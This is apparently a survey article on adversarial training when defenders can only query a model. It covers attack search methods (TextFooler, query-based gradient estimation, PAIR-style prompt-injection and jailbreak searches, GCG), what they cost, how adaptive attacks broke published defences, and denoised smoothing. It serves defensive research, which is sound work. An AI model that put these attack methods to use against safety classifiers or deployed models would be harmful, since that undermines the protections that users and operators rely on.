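# Adversarial training by querying a model: what attack examples cost and how much protection they give

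## Adversarial training and what query access changes

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to attack. The defender collects adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately written or altered to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output. The defender then pairs each example with the correct response and trains the model on the pairs. The model under attack is called the victim model, and it is usually the same model that the defender wants to protect.

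In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The two pictures look the same to a person. The radiology review *Convolutional neural networks* reprints them with the classifier's answers, which were "panda" at 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" at 99.3% after it.

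Attacks on text work differently. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One film review in their data complained of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed the classifier's label from negative to positive. The substitutions affected human judges much less. On a sample of 100 altered reviews, their labels for the altered and original versions agreed 92% of the time.

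An attacker can brighten a pixel very slightly and use calculus to tell whether the change helps, but a word can't be moved slightly towards its synonym. The attacker has to swap the word, run the model and look at the result. Each such trial, in which one input is sent to the victim model and an output comes back, is a query. An attacker or defender who can only send queries has query access, and can't see the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or gradients (the slopes that calculus supplies).

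### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula. For a training set of $n$ examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input and $y_i$ is its correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. The weights are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer. The inner "max" is the attack search, which looks for the allowed change that gives the highest loss on one input. The sum divided by $n$ averages these highest losses over the data. The outer "min" is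 training, which looks for the weights that make this average as small as possible.

If the loss stays small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack works. The formula doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, so choosing the attack space $\mathcal{S}$ means guessing which changes an attacker will make.

A search returns the worst change it found, which may be far from the worst possible, so a weak search can make a vulnerable model look safe. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on examples from a quick one-step search with a large $\varepsilon$, the networks learned to handle exactly those examples but had no resistance to a search that took several steps.

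*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) sets out the changes the formula needs for language models. The input is now a prompt, and $\delta$ is typically a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attacker appends to it. The attacker usually wants one particular harmful continuation, so the search looks for a $\delta$ that makes that continuation more likely, whereas in an image attack any wrong label would be enough. Training then raises the probability of a safe reply and lowers that of the harmful one.

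### One training step, with gradients and then with queries

A gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises for every number in the input at once. Mądry and colleagues used this to train a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They started from a random point near the original image. In each round, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moved each pixel value by 2 (on a scale of 0 to 255) in the direction that raised the loss, and limited its total change from the original to 8. Seven rounds produced the adversarial example. They then computed the gradient with respect to the weights and made an ordinary training update on the altered image with its correct label. The trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-round search.

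The protection comes from the search for attack examples, as a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows. On handwritten digits, a network without adversarial training got 89.4% of attacked images wrong. Training on examples from a one-step gradient search reduced that to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, used an inner search that can only query the model to train language models against prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in data that a model reads for a user. Each training case starts with a user's task and some data with a foreign instruction planted in it. A second language model, the attacker, proposes eight rewordings of the planted instruction, and the latest version of the victim model responds to each. A third model, the judge, scores each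 response from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the planted instruction. The search keeps the highest-scoring wording and gives the attacker a record of recent attempts with the judge's comments before the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 tries, the injection that was kept is added to the training data.

The outer half of the step, which updates the model, has hardly changed. Chen and colleagues have access to the weights and use gradients to raise the probability of the original model's answer to the clean data and lower that of the answer that follows the injection. But the inner half, which searches for an attack, now takes up to 240 generated responses per training case instead of seven gradient rounds, plus the calls to the attacker and the judge. If every search runs its full length, the 19,157 training cases require about 4.6 million responses from the victim model. The run took 18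 hours on 16 H200 GPUs for a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Queries also differ in how much they reveal. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access: full knowledge of weights and gradients, output scores such as the probability of each label, and the final output alone. The last two both count as query access, but scores help an attacker much more. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, measures how far the classifier's confidence falls, and replaces the words that matter most with synonyms. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead of using this ranking, BERT, a widely used language model, classified 68.3% of attacked film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% with the ranking. Chen and colleagues' search receives only text from the victim model, so the judge model supplies the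 score.

### Two situations for the defender

The literature uses "black box" for two quite different predicaments, and results from one do not automatically hold in the other.

In the first case, the defender owns the model and can update its weights, but has to find attacks by querying it. One reason is that when the attacks are text, the model's gradients point to places where no token lies, so even a gradient-guided search has to test many candidates by running the model. R2D2, an earlier method of adversarial training for language models, used such a search. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 2,565 forward passes through the model for each example, and only 5 backward passes to compute gradients.

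Program files are a harder case. A malware detector usually reads a list of numerical features that software has extracted from the file. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) explain in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that this conversion generally can't be reversed. A gradient may therefore show which features to alter, but there is generally no way to turn the altered features back into a working program. The search has to edit the file itself, keep it working, and query the detector after each attempt.

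In the second situation the defender cannot touch the model at all, perhaps because another company owns it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, state the problem formally: given a fixed model $f$, build a more robust system around it using only inputs and outputs. Their answer is to put a trainable component $D_\theta$, a denoiser that cleans up the image, in front of the model, so that the whole system computes $f(D_\theta(x))$. Only the denoiser's weights can change. (They train it on random noise and not on searched attacks, which makes the method a close relative of adversarial training.)

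The defender now also needs queries to improve the denoiser, because this requires knowing how the output of $f$ responds to small changes in the denoiser's output. The defender cannot observe this gradient directly. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by changing the input to $f$ slightly in $q$ random directions, recording how much the output changes each time, and averaging. The variance of the estimate grows roughly as $d/q$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a few hundred queries give a very noisy estimate, while changing each value separately takes about 3,000 queries per image.

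Users of commercial language models are mostly in this second position. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tests seven models against jailbreaks (users' attempts to get forbidden output). Its threat model lets the defender filter inputs, change the system prompt and classify outputs, but not change the weights. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes one such defense, a language model trained on simulated injections to strip planted instructions from data before the main model reads it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions about the space of prompts, no wrapper that processes the input before the model reads it can make every output safe if the wrapper is continuous and preserves the model's usefulness. Their proof does not cover retraining the model.

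### Attack success rates, budgets and adaptive attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attack works within its budget. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, write it as

$$\hat{R}(M,\pi,\lambda)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{trial } i \text{ succeeds within } \lambda \text{ steps}\right]$$

where $M$ is the victim model, $\pi$ the attack method, $\lambda$ the budget and $N$ the number of cases; the bold $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The figure means little without $\lambda$. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine one model that complies with a harmful request at once and another that gives in on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten, both score 100%. With a budget of one, the second scores zero.

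Equal budgets also don't mean equal effort. One attack step may be a single query with a ready-made template, or it may involve 128 candidate strings and a gradient. Sometimes the reported number of tries leaves out most of the work. Chen and colleagues report success within 10 tries for PISmith, an attack that trains its own attacker model by reinforcement learning, and within 800 tries for two other attacks. But under their settings, the PISmith attacker makes about 15,000 practice attempts before those 10 tries (15 attempts at each of 100 examples, over 10 passes).

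The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether the attack search ran against the finished defence. A low rate in a static test, which replays stored attacks, is very weak evidence of protection. An adaptive attack searches afresh against the defended model, ideally with the defence's design in mind, and can succeed far more often. Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trained models on injections from fixed templates. On an 8-billion-parameter model, they measured a success rate of 1.8% for static injections and 89.1% for an adaptive search with 800 tries. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, and found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

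### Fresh examples or a stored set

In online training, the defender makes new adversarial examples against each successive version of the model, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014. In fixed-set training, the defender generates the examples once, stores them and trains on them. Dyrmishi and colleagues reserve "adversarial training" for the online kind. They call fixed-set training "adversarial retraining", while Xhonneux and colleagues call it data augmentation.

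A stored set of attack examples may be of limited use because it records the model's weaknesses before training changes them. A small experiment by Jin and colleagues fits that worry. They added TextFooler's successes against BERT to the training data and trained BERT again from scratch, but accuracy under attack on film reviews rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%. Chen and colleagues got much better results. They trained a different model, with 27 billion parameters, on the unchanged injections that their online run had produced against the 8-billion-parameter model. The success rate of an adaptive search with 800 tries fell from 100% against the undefended version to 13.3%, close to the 12.3% for the smaller model with online training. The stored examples can't safely be credited with all of that fall, since Chen and colleagues also changed the training loss, to which they attribute a separate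 reduction of 2.4 to 4.6 times. Even so, a fixed set from a strong search can evidently give considerable protection.

### What "unseen" can mean

Defenders often report that a model resists unseen attacks, but "unseen" covers several levels of difficulty. The easiest attacks to resist come from running the same search on images or prompts that were absent from training, and any adequate test includes at least these.

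A stronger search makes more queries to the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven rounds of search, and it kept 50.0% accuracy against seven rounds and 45.8% against twenty, a modest loss. Accuracy can fall much further if the attacker is allowed to make bigger changes to the image. The accuracy of their handwritten-digit network dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded the size used in training.

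Another test is a new attack family, one that works by a different method. Chen and colleagues trained against PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewording an attack in response to feedback, and tested against three attacks that they call unseen. Two of the three also use a language model to revise candidates in response to scores, so they are arguably closer to a stronger search than to a new family. PISmith, which uses a specially trained attacker, is more clearly a new family. It succeeded in 7.0% of cases against the 8-billion-parameter model.

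A new domain changes the task around the attack. Chen and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model only on simple instruction-following, then tested it as an agent that uses tools such as email. An adaptive search with 800 tries succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 81.3% for the undefended model. A test can combine these grades of novelty, but one that changes the domain and keeps a familiar attack is little evidence of protection against a new family of attacks.

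### Cost, coverage and unseen success

How well adversarial training by query can work depends partly on how long each attack example takes to generate, because that limits how many examples a defender can use. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 45.3 seconds per example for an attack that edits real malware files, compared with 0.002 seconds for a gradient attack that changes only the features.

Coverage is how much of the attack space those examples represent. It is meaningful only under a stated measure, such as how close the nearest training example is to a given attack. Counting examples doesn't help because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{89}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, so every training set contains a vanishing fraction of them.

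The third quantity, the success rate of unseen attacks, is the one that matters to people who rely on the model, and it can't necessarily be inferred from the other two. A few thousand examples may train a model to ignore planted instructions in general, or only those phrased the way one attacker model tends to produce them. The examples cost the same in either case.

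## The cost of finding adversarial examples by query

In adversarial training by query, the defender pays for an attack search on every training example, and pays again whenever the examples need replacing. The total is roughly

$$C = N \times R \times (q\,p_v + a\,p_a + j\,p_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $R$ is the number of times the defender generates the whole set. Each search sends $q$ queries to the victim model at a price of $p_v$ each. If language models help to run the search, it also makes $a$ calls to an attacker model, which writes candidate attacks, and $j$ calls to a judge model, which scores the results, at prices $p_a$ and $p_j$. The prices can be in dollars, seconds or units of computation. Updating the weights costs extra, but a defender pays for that with any kind of training data.

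The total number of queries is the number of examples, times the queries per example, times the number of times the set is generated, so even moderate values give a large total. For example, generating a set of 10,000 examples five times, at 1,000 queries per example, takes 50 million queries.

### Failed searches and stale examples

A search that succeeds can stop at once, while one that fails uses its whole budget. Suppose that a share $s$ of searches succeeds, that each success takes $q_{\text{hit}}$ queries on average, and that each failure takes the full budget $B$. The number of queries per successful example is then

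$$\frac{q}{s} = q_{\text{hit}} + \frac{1-s}{s}\,B$$

When $s$ is small, the second term dominates. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) attacked two classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs with a budget of 4,000 queries per image. Against an ordinary classifier, 98.8% of searches succeeded, and each adversarial example took an average of 1,091 queries, counting failed searches. Against a classifier that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained, 38.1% succeeded, and each example took 7,371. By the formula, successful searches against the robust classifier took about 870 queries each, and failures account for the other 6,500. The comparison understates the gap between the classifiers, because the attack on the ordinary one had to produce a particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted as a success against the robust one. On handwritten digits, 4.7% of searches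 against the robust network succeeded, and each example took 83,881 queries.

Adversarial training therefore gets more expensive as it starts to work. This is easy to miss in published figures, which often cover only successful attacks. Chen and colleagues report that a successful attack on their 27-billion-parameter model took an average of 26 queries before training and 227 after, and that the mean cost rose from $0.88 to $34.90. But only 7 of the 80 searches succeeded after training. If each failed search used all of its 800 queries, the attacker needed about 210 queries per success before training and about 8,600 after.

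A failed search can still help the defender, because min-max training uses the worst input found, whether or not it fools the model. Chen and colleagues train on the highest-scoring injection from each search, even if it fails the final check. This keeps the amount of searching per example fixed, but the attacks get weaker as training goes on, and the search rarely found effective injections after training step 30. If a step is one update on 256 examples, the whole run had about 75 steps, so about 60% of the searching came after step 30 and produced injections that mostly failed. It is hard to say what the model learned from them. A second run that stopped searching at step 30 would help answer this.

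A defender can also save queries by giving up early on difficult inputs. The easiest tenth of the ImageNet photographs that Suya and colleagues attacked took 1,522 queries each, compared with a mean of 14,828 for all the photographs. A defender who keeps only the easiest tenth uses about 90% fewer queries per example, but the training set then contains only the model's easiest mistakes.

The formula includes the factor $R$ because examples become less effective as training removes the weaknesses they exploit. Suya and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how fast this happens. Attack images made on three ordinary networks fooled another ordinary network 63.6% of the time, but fooled an adversarially trained one only 10.1% of the time. Images made on two other adversarially trained networks fooled it 40.7% of the time. These results compare separate networks, not one network before and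 after training, but they suggest that examples from the start of a run would seldom work on the model at its end. However, Chen and colleagues successfully trained a second model on stored injections. Some examples evidently keep much of their effectiveness, and a defender who has such examples can use $R=1$.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

Most early query attacks on images tried to reconstruct the gradient that the attacker couldn't see. The direct way is the method of finite differences. The attacker raises one input value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two losses:

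$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ is a vector that changes only the $i$-th value. Two queries give one component of the gradient, so an input with $d$ values takes $2d$ queries. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so each step of the search needs 6,144 queries. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, each step needs 536,406. A one-sided version, which compares each change with the unaltered image, takes about half as many queries but is less accurate.

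In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (2018), Bhagoji, He and colleagues ran ten such steps on each CIFAR-10 image. This took 61,440 queries and 32 seconds per image, and it succeeded every time, as did the same attack with true gradients. To save queries, they then sorted the pixel values into random groups of eight and measured one slope per group. Ten steps now took 7,680 queries and about 4 seconds per image, and 99% of the attacks still worked. With only one step, grouping cut the success rate from 86.0% to 66.8%. Grouping makes each estimate worse, but later steps seem to correct most of the error.

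Random directions break the link between image size and query count altogether. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, added a pattern of random noise to the image, subtracted the same pattern from it, and compared the model's two answers. Their estimate averages over $n$ patterns:

$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\bigr]\,u_i$$

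$F$ is the score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the probability of the chosen wrong label. Each $u_i$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The bracket divided by $2\sigma$ is approximately the slope of $F$ along $u_i$, and multiplying it by $u_i$ gives a vector along that direction. When $\sigma$ is small, the average of these vectors over all possible random patterns is close to the true gradient, so the estimate has almost no bias, however few patterns the attacker uses. The estimate takes $2n$ queries, and the attacker chooses $n$.

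A small $n$ makes the gradient estimate noisy. With 50 patterns (100 queries) on a CIFAR-10 image, the estimate is typically at an angle of about 83 degrees to the true gradient, and at 90 degrees it would be useless. A small enough step in the estimated direction still raises the score, and the errors partly cancel over many steps. Ilyas and colleagues needed an average of 4,910 queries per CIFAR-10 image for a complete attack, fewer than the two-sided finite-difference method uses to estimate one gradient.

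### What the early image attacks add up to

The 2017 paper reports using 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods. One of those methods, ZOO, estimated the gradient one input value at a time and took about 510,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image, by Bhagoji and colleagues' count. Ilyas and colleagues needed an average of 24,780 queries per image on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger.

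Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Clarifai's classifier for indecent images. They succeeded on 20 of the 21 images they tried, using about 200 queries and roughly a minute per image. At that rate, a training set of 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's, would take 10 million queries and almost 35 days if the searches ran one after another. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for the same service, so a single attack would cost about $0.48 and the full set $24,000. A defender who made a fresh set for each of ten training passes would pay $240,000 and wait almost a year. These estimates rest on 21 images and an undefended classifier, and Suya and colleagues' figures suggest that later sets would cost more than the first.

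The cost also depends on how much information the model returns with each query. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier. When it returned the probabilities of all labels, the median attack took 11,550 queries, which would cost about $28 per example at $2.40 per 1,000 queries. With only the top label and its probability, the median rose to 49,624 queries (about $119), and with the top label alone it rose to 2.7 million (about $6,480).

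The number of queries jumps to millions when the model returns only a label, because the label doesn't change when the image changes slightly and so gives no slope to follow. The attacker has to construct a score by adding random noise to many copies of the image and counting how often the wanted label appears, so each value of $F$ in the gradient estimate takes a whole batch of queries. Coarsely rounding the scores also weakens attacks. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities to two decimal places and left the attack settings unchanged, none of their attacks succeeded more than 28% of the time. A defender who runs the model can avoid this problem by reading the exact scores, but one who rents access may not be able to.

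### Search driven by a language model

Image classifiers are also very fast. Bhagoji and colleagues made 61,440 queries in 32 seconds, or about half a millisecond per query. A language model takes far longer because it has to generate a whole reply, and the reply is text, with no score for how close the attack came. A search for attacks on a language model therefore has to manage with hundreds of queries and make better use of each.

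An attacker model revises its candidates using a judge model's scores in place of a classifier's confidence. Each score takes one call to the judge, whereas the label-only image attack needed a batch of extra queries to the victim. That call may still use more computation than the query it scores. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured judge inputs of about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens and victim replies of about 180 to 320. By their accounting, in which computation grows with model size times text length, a judge as large as the victim uses roughly eight times as much computation as the victim's reply.

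Chen and colleagues used such a search at full scale in SecPO, their adversarial training run against prompt injection, described in October 2026. For each of 19,157 training examples, they ran eight searches in parallel for 30 rounds. The first round tested eight ready-made candidates, and the other 29 each tested eight revisions. After the search, the victim model responded once more to the best injection, and judge models made nine yes-or-no checks of that response. The call counts below assume that each revision and each score takes one call.

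| Item | Per training example | Whole run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Victim responses during the search | 240 | 4,597,680 |
| Attacker calls | 232 | 4,444,424 |
| Judge scores | 240 | 4,597,680 |
| Final victim responses | 1 | 19,157 |
| Final checks | 9 | 172,413 |

The total is about 13.8 million calls, and only a third of them go to the model being trained. $R$ is 1 here because the run passes through the data once and attacks each example using the current version of the model.

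The run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. Eight of the GPUs trained the model while the other eight served it to the search, so each serving GPU produced about 32,000 responses an hour. Training the 27-billion-parameter model on the stored injections took only 7 hours on 8 GPUs, or 56 GPU-hours, even though it has more than three times as many parameters as the model in the first run. Most of the first run's GPU-hours evidently went to the search rather than to updating the weights.

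The GPU-hours leave out the attacker and judge, which were Google's Gemini models running on Google's hardware. The paper's test costs allow a rough estimate of what these would cost. Chen and colleagues' newer test program uses cheap models for both roles and gives each of 80 agent tasks up to 800 tries for less than $200 in total, or about 0.3 cents per try. At that rate, the 4.6 million tries of the training run would cost about $14,000. The older set-up used a more expensive attacker, and its successful attacks on the trained model cost about 15 cents per try, which would bring the total to roughly $700,000. Both totals are only rough estimates, since the tasks and models differ. But the fifty-fold difference in price is much larger than the eightfold saving in queries that Bhagoji and colleagues got by grouping pixel values.

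### What parallel calls save

Generating the victim model's 4.6 million responses one at a time, at one second each, would have taken 53 days. Chen and colleagues instead ran each stage of a round (attacker, victim, judge) for all the examples in a batch at once. With 256 examples per batch and eight candidates per example, each stage consists of 2,048 simultaneous calls.

Making many calls at once saves time, but it doesn't change the number of queries or the charge for each one, so a defender who pays by the token pays the same total. A service that limits the rate of requests may not allow it.

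The rounds of a search have to run in order, because the attacker model can't write new candidates until the previous round has been scored. With three stages per round, 30 rounds make about 90 consecutive stages. Over about 75 batches, that comes to some 6,700 stages in 18 hours, or just under 10 seconds each, including the time for weight updates. Testing 16 candidates per round instead of 8 would double the calls but hardly lengthen the run if there were enough servers, whereas doubling the number of rounds would also double the waiting time. A defender who is short of time therefore has a reason to test more candidates in fewer rounds, even if a longer search would find stronger attacks.

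Larger batches would allow more calls at once, but they would reintroduce staleness because every example in a batch comes from an attack on the same version of the model. Using a single batch of 19,157 examples would amount to fixed-set training.

### Trained attackers and token gradients

Chen and colleagues considered two other kinds of search and rejected both because they require too many resources. One uses reinforcement learning to make the attacker model better at attacking a particular victim model. They call this almost infeasible outside the leading AI companies, because the attacker has to keep learning as the victim changes.

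The obstacle is probably training the attacker rather than the number of queries. PISmith, the trained attacker in their tests, makes about 15,000 practice attempts and then 10 tries per target. If a defender trained such an attacker from scratch before each of 75 updates, then used 10 tries on every training example, the victim model would produce about 1.3 million responses, less than a third of the number in the SecPO run. But the defender would also have to run 75 rounds of training for a second model, here one with 4 billion parameters, and each round would have to wait for the victim's latest update. Updating one attacker continuously would take less compute than restarting it each time. The formula's term for attacker calls is too simple for this case, because most of the compute is used before the attacker writes its first usable example. Further examples then take little compute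 until the victim changes.

The other kind of search follows gradients over tokens, so it needs the model's weights. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested GCG, a widely used method of this type. At each step, GCG uses one gradient computation to shortlist token replacements, then runs the model on 128 candidate strings. On one 8-billion-parameter model, GCG needed 521 trillion arithmetic operations per prompt to reach a 50% success rate, while PAIR, the type of search that SecPO uses, needed 80 trillion. Ten steps on 200 harmful requests took 3 to 10 hours of GPU time with GCG and 0.5 to 1 hour with PAIR.

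Chen and colleagues estimate that the fastest versions of gradient search take about one GPU-minute per example, and conclude that this is still too slow for training. That is less clear from their own figures. At that rate, 19,157 examples take 319 GPU-hours, or 20 hours on 16 GPUs, which is close to the length of the SecPO run, and the defender pays nothing for an outside attacker model. Their other objection seems stronger. Gradient search tends to produce unreadable strings, which a filter for improbable text can remove, and an attacker without the weights can't run it. A defender worried about fluent injections would therefore be training on the wrong examples. Some defenders accept examples that differ even more from the attack they fear because the savings are so large. Attacking a language model's internal representation of words gives a 299-fold saving, and attacking malware features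 instead of files gives a 22,650-fold saving.

### Measured costs in 2025 and 2026

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared 13 jailbreak methods on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, and counted the tokens that the attacked model and any helper models processed. The table shows five of them. The last column is the number of tokens per harmful request divided by the success rate on the same model, assuming that the averages include failed attempts.

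| Method | Tokens per request | Seconds per request | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeAttacker (fixed template) | 889 | 15 | 57.5% | 1,500 |
| BON (random changes to the text) | 28,781 | 127 | 11.0% | 262,000 |
| PAIR (rewording by a language model) | 74,162 | 112 | 37.0% | 200,000 |
| ActorBreaker (conversation over several turns) | 81,789 | 336 | 68.0% | 120,000 |
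| LLM-Adaptive (search over tokens) | 444,005 | 668 | 97.0% | 458,000 |

Counting failures changes the ranking of the methods here too. Random changes use less than half the resources PAIR does per request, but more per success. ActorBreaker uses more than PAIR per request, but not per success. To produce 19,157 examples at these rates, PAIR would process 1.4 billion tokens and take 25 days without parallel calls, and LLM-Adaptive would process 8.5 billion and take 148 days.

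Each of the other four methods in the table costs at least about 80 times as much per success as the fixed template. The template's low cost is an advantage only if its examples resemble what a determined attacker would send. Meta-SecAlign was trained on template injections and then broken by adaptive search, which is a reason not to give up search.

Random variation can also take a lot of GPU time. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) reports 1,831 hours on A100 GPUs for testing 100 random variants of each of 520 prompts. Finding adversarial token sequences for all the models in that study, in six prompt configurations and at three lengths, took 2,664 hours. The random method uses less compute per candidate, but it has no score to guide it, so it tests more candidates, which offsets the saving.

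For comparison, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives the full training time for models that rank documents or grade answers. The training combined four methods, including word swaps guided by gradients, so the defender needed access to the weights. A small document-retrieval model took about 20 hours on one H100 GPU. A ranking model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 40 hours on four, or 160 GPU-hours, while a grading model with 3 billion parameters took only 36 GPU-hours, so model size is evidently a poor predictor of training time. Testing takes additional GPU time. The most compute-intensive attack search against one trained grading model, with up to 512 steps of word swaps, took about 24 GPU-hours, two-thirds of the model's training time.

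## Experiments on models the defender cannot alter

When a defender can query a model but can't retrain it, any protection has to come from a wrapper, a component that processes the input before the model reads it or checks the output afterwards. Some defences look like wrappers but don't qualify because they need access to the model's parameters. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives the example of SafeDecoding, which acts while a language model generates its reply.

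The image wrappers described below are trained with random noise instead of attack examples, and they have a mathematical guarantee. The language-model wrappers are prompts and filters trained on attacks, without such a guarantee.

### Denoised smoothing

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, protected image classifiers by making them vote on noisy copies of each image. The procedure has four steps:

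1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Pass each copy through a denoiser trained to remove this kind of noise.
3. Send each cleaned copy to the classifier, at one query per copy.
4. Return the label that the classifier gives most often.

In symbols, the protected classifier is

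$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\left[f(D_\theta(x+\delta))=c\right],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where $f$ is the original classifier, $D_\theta$ is the denoiser and $c$ runs over the labels.

The guarantee comes from the noise. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the noisy copies of the shifted image are distributed almost as before, so the share of votes for each label can change only a little. A label with a large enough lead must still win. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than

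$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This certificate covers every change within the radius $R$, however the attacker finds it, so the defender doesn't need to list attacks or search for them. The denoiser only has to remove the noise that the defender added, not detect adversarial changes.

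However, the certified changes are small. A change of norm 0.25 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by about one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacks that Mądry and colleagues trained against could move every value by 8 steps, a norm of about 1.74. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that get the correct label with a certified radius above a given value.

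Each certificate also takes many queries, because the defender has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. With $\sigma=0.25$, if 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.933, which certifies a radius of about 0.38. If 10,000 copies all got the same label, the certified radius would be about 0.80. At Clarifai's price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, 100 copies cost $0.24 per image and 10,000 cost $24. The user keeps paying this after training, for every image that needs a certificate.

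Salman and colleagues tested a standard ImageNet classifier at a radius of 0.5. Voting without a denoiser gave a certified accuracy of 4%, because ordinary classifiers often misclassify noisy images. Adding a denoiser raised it to 31% without access to the classifier's gradients and 33% with access. They also put denoisers in front of four commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 queries for each of 100 images, and certified accuracy improved on all four.

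### Training the denoiser by query

A denoiser trained only to restore the original image can lose details that the classifier relies on. Salman and colleagues got better certificates from denoisers that were also trained to preserve the classifier's label, even though these left strange artefacts in the pictures. But training of this kind needs gradients through the classifier. For classifiers they could only query, they trained the denoiser on other classifiers and relied on the result carrying over. Zhang and colleagues object that a suitable stand-in may be hard to find, for instance for a specialised medical model, and train the denoiser by querying the real classifier. Their loss has two terms:

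$$\|D_\theta(x+\delta)-x\|_2^2\;+\;\gamma\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\bigl(f(D_\theta(x+\delta)),\,f(x)\bigr)$$

The first term measures how well the denoiser restores the image, and its gradient can be computed without queries. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, measures how much the classifier's output on the cleaned image differs from its output on the original. The defender has to estimate this term's gradient from queries.

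Zhang and colleagues first tried training a denoiser directly with estimated gradients on CIFAR-10, but the estimates, each made from 192 random directions, were too noisy. Accuracy on clean images was 44.8%, compared with 71.8% for a denoiser trained with true gradients, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 5.1%, compared with 30.2%.

Their solution, ZO-AE-DS, adds an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the image from that list. They trained it on images alone, without queries, then froze the decoder and treated it as part of the classifier. The combined black box takes 192 numbers instead of 3,072 pixel values, so 192 small changes, one to each number, are enough to estimate every slope. They then use ordinary calculus to extend the estimate back through the encoder and the denoiser, whose weights the defender controls.

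The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The first row is for a classifier whose own weights were trained on noisy images, and a defender with only query access can't do that training.

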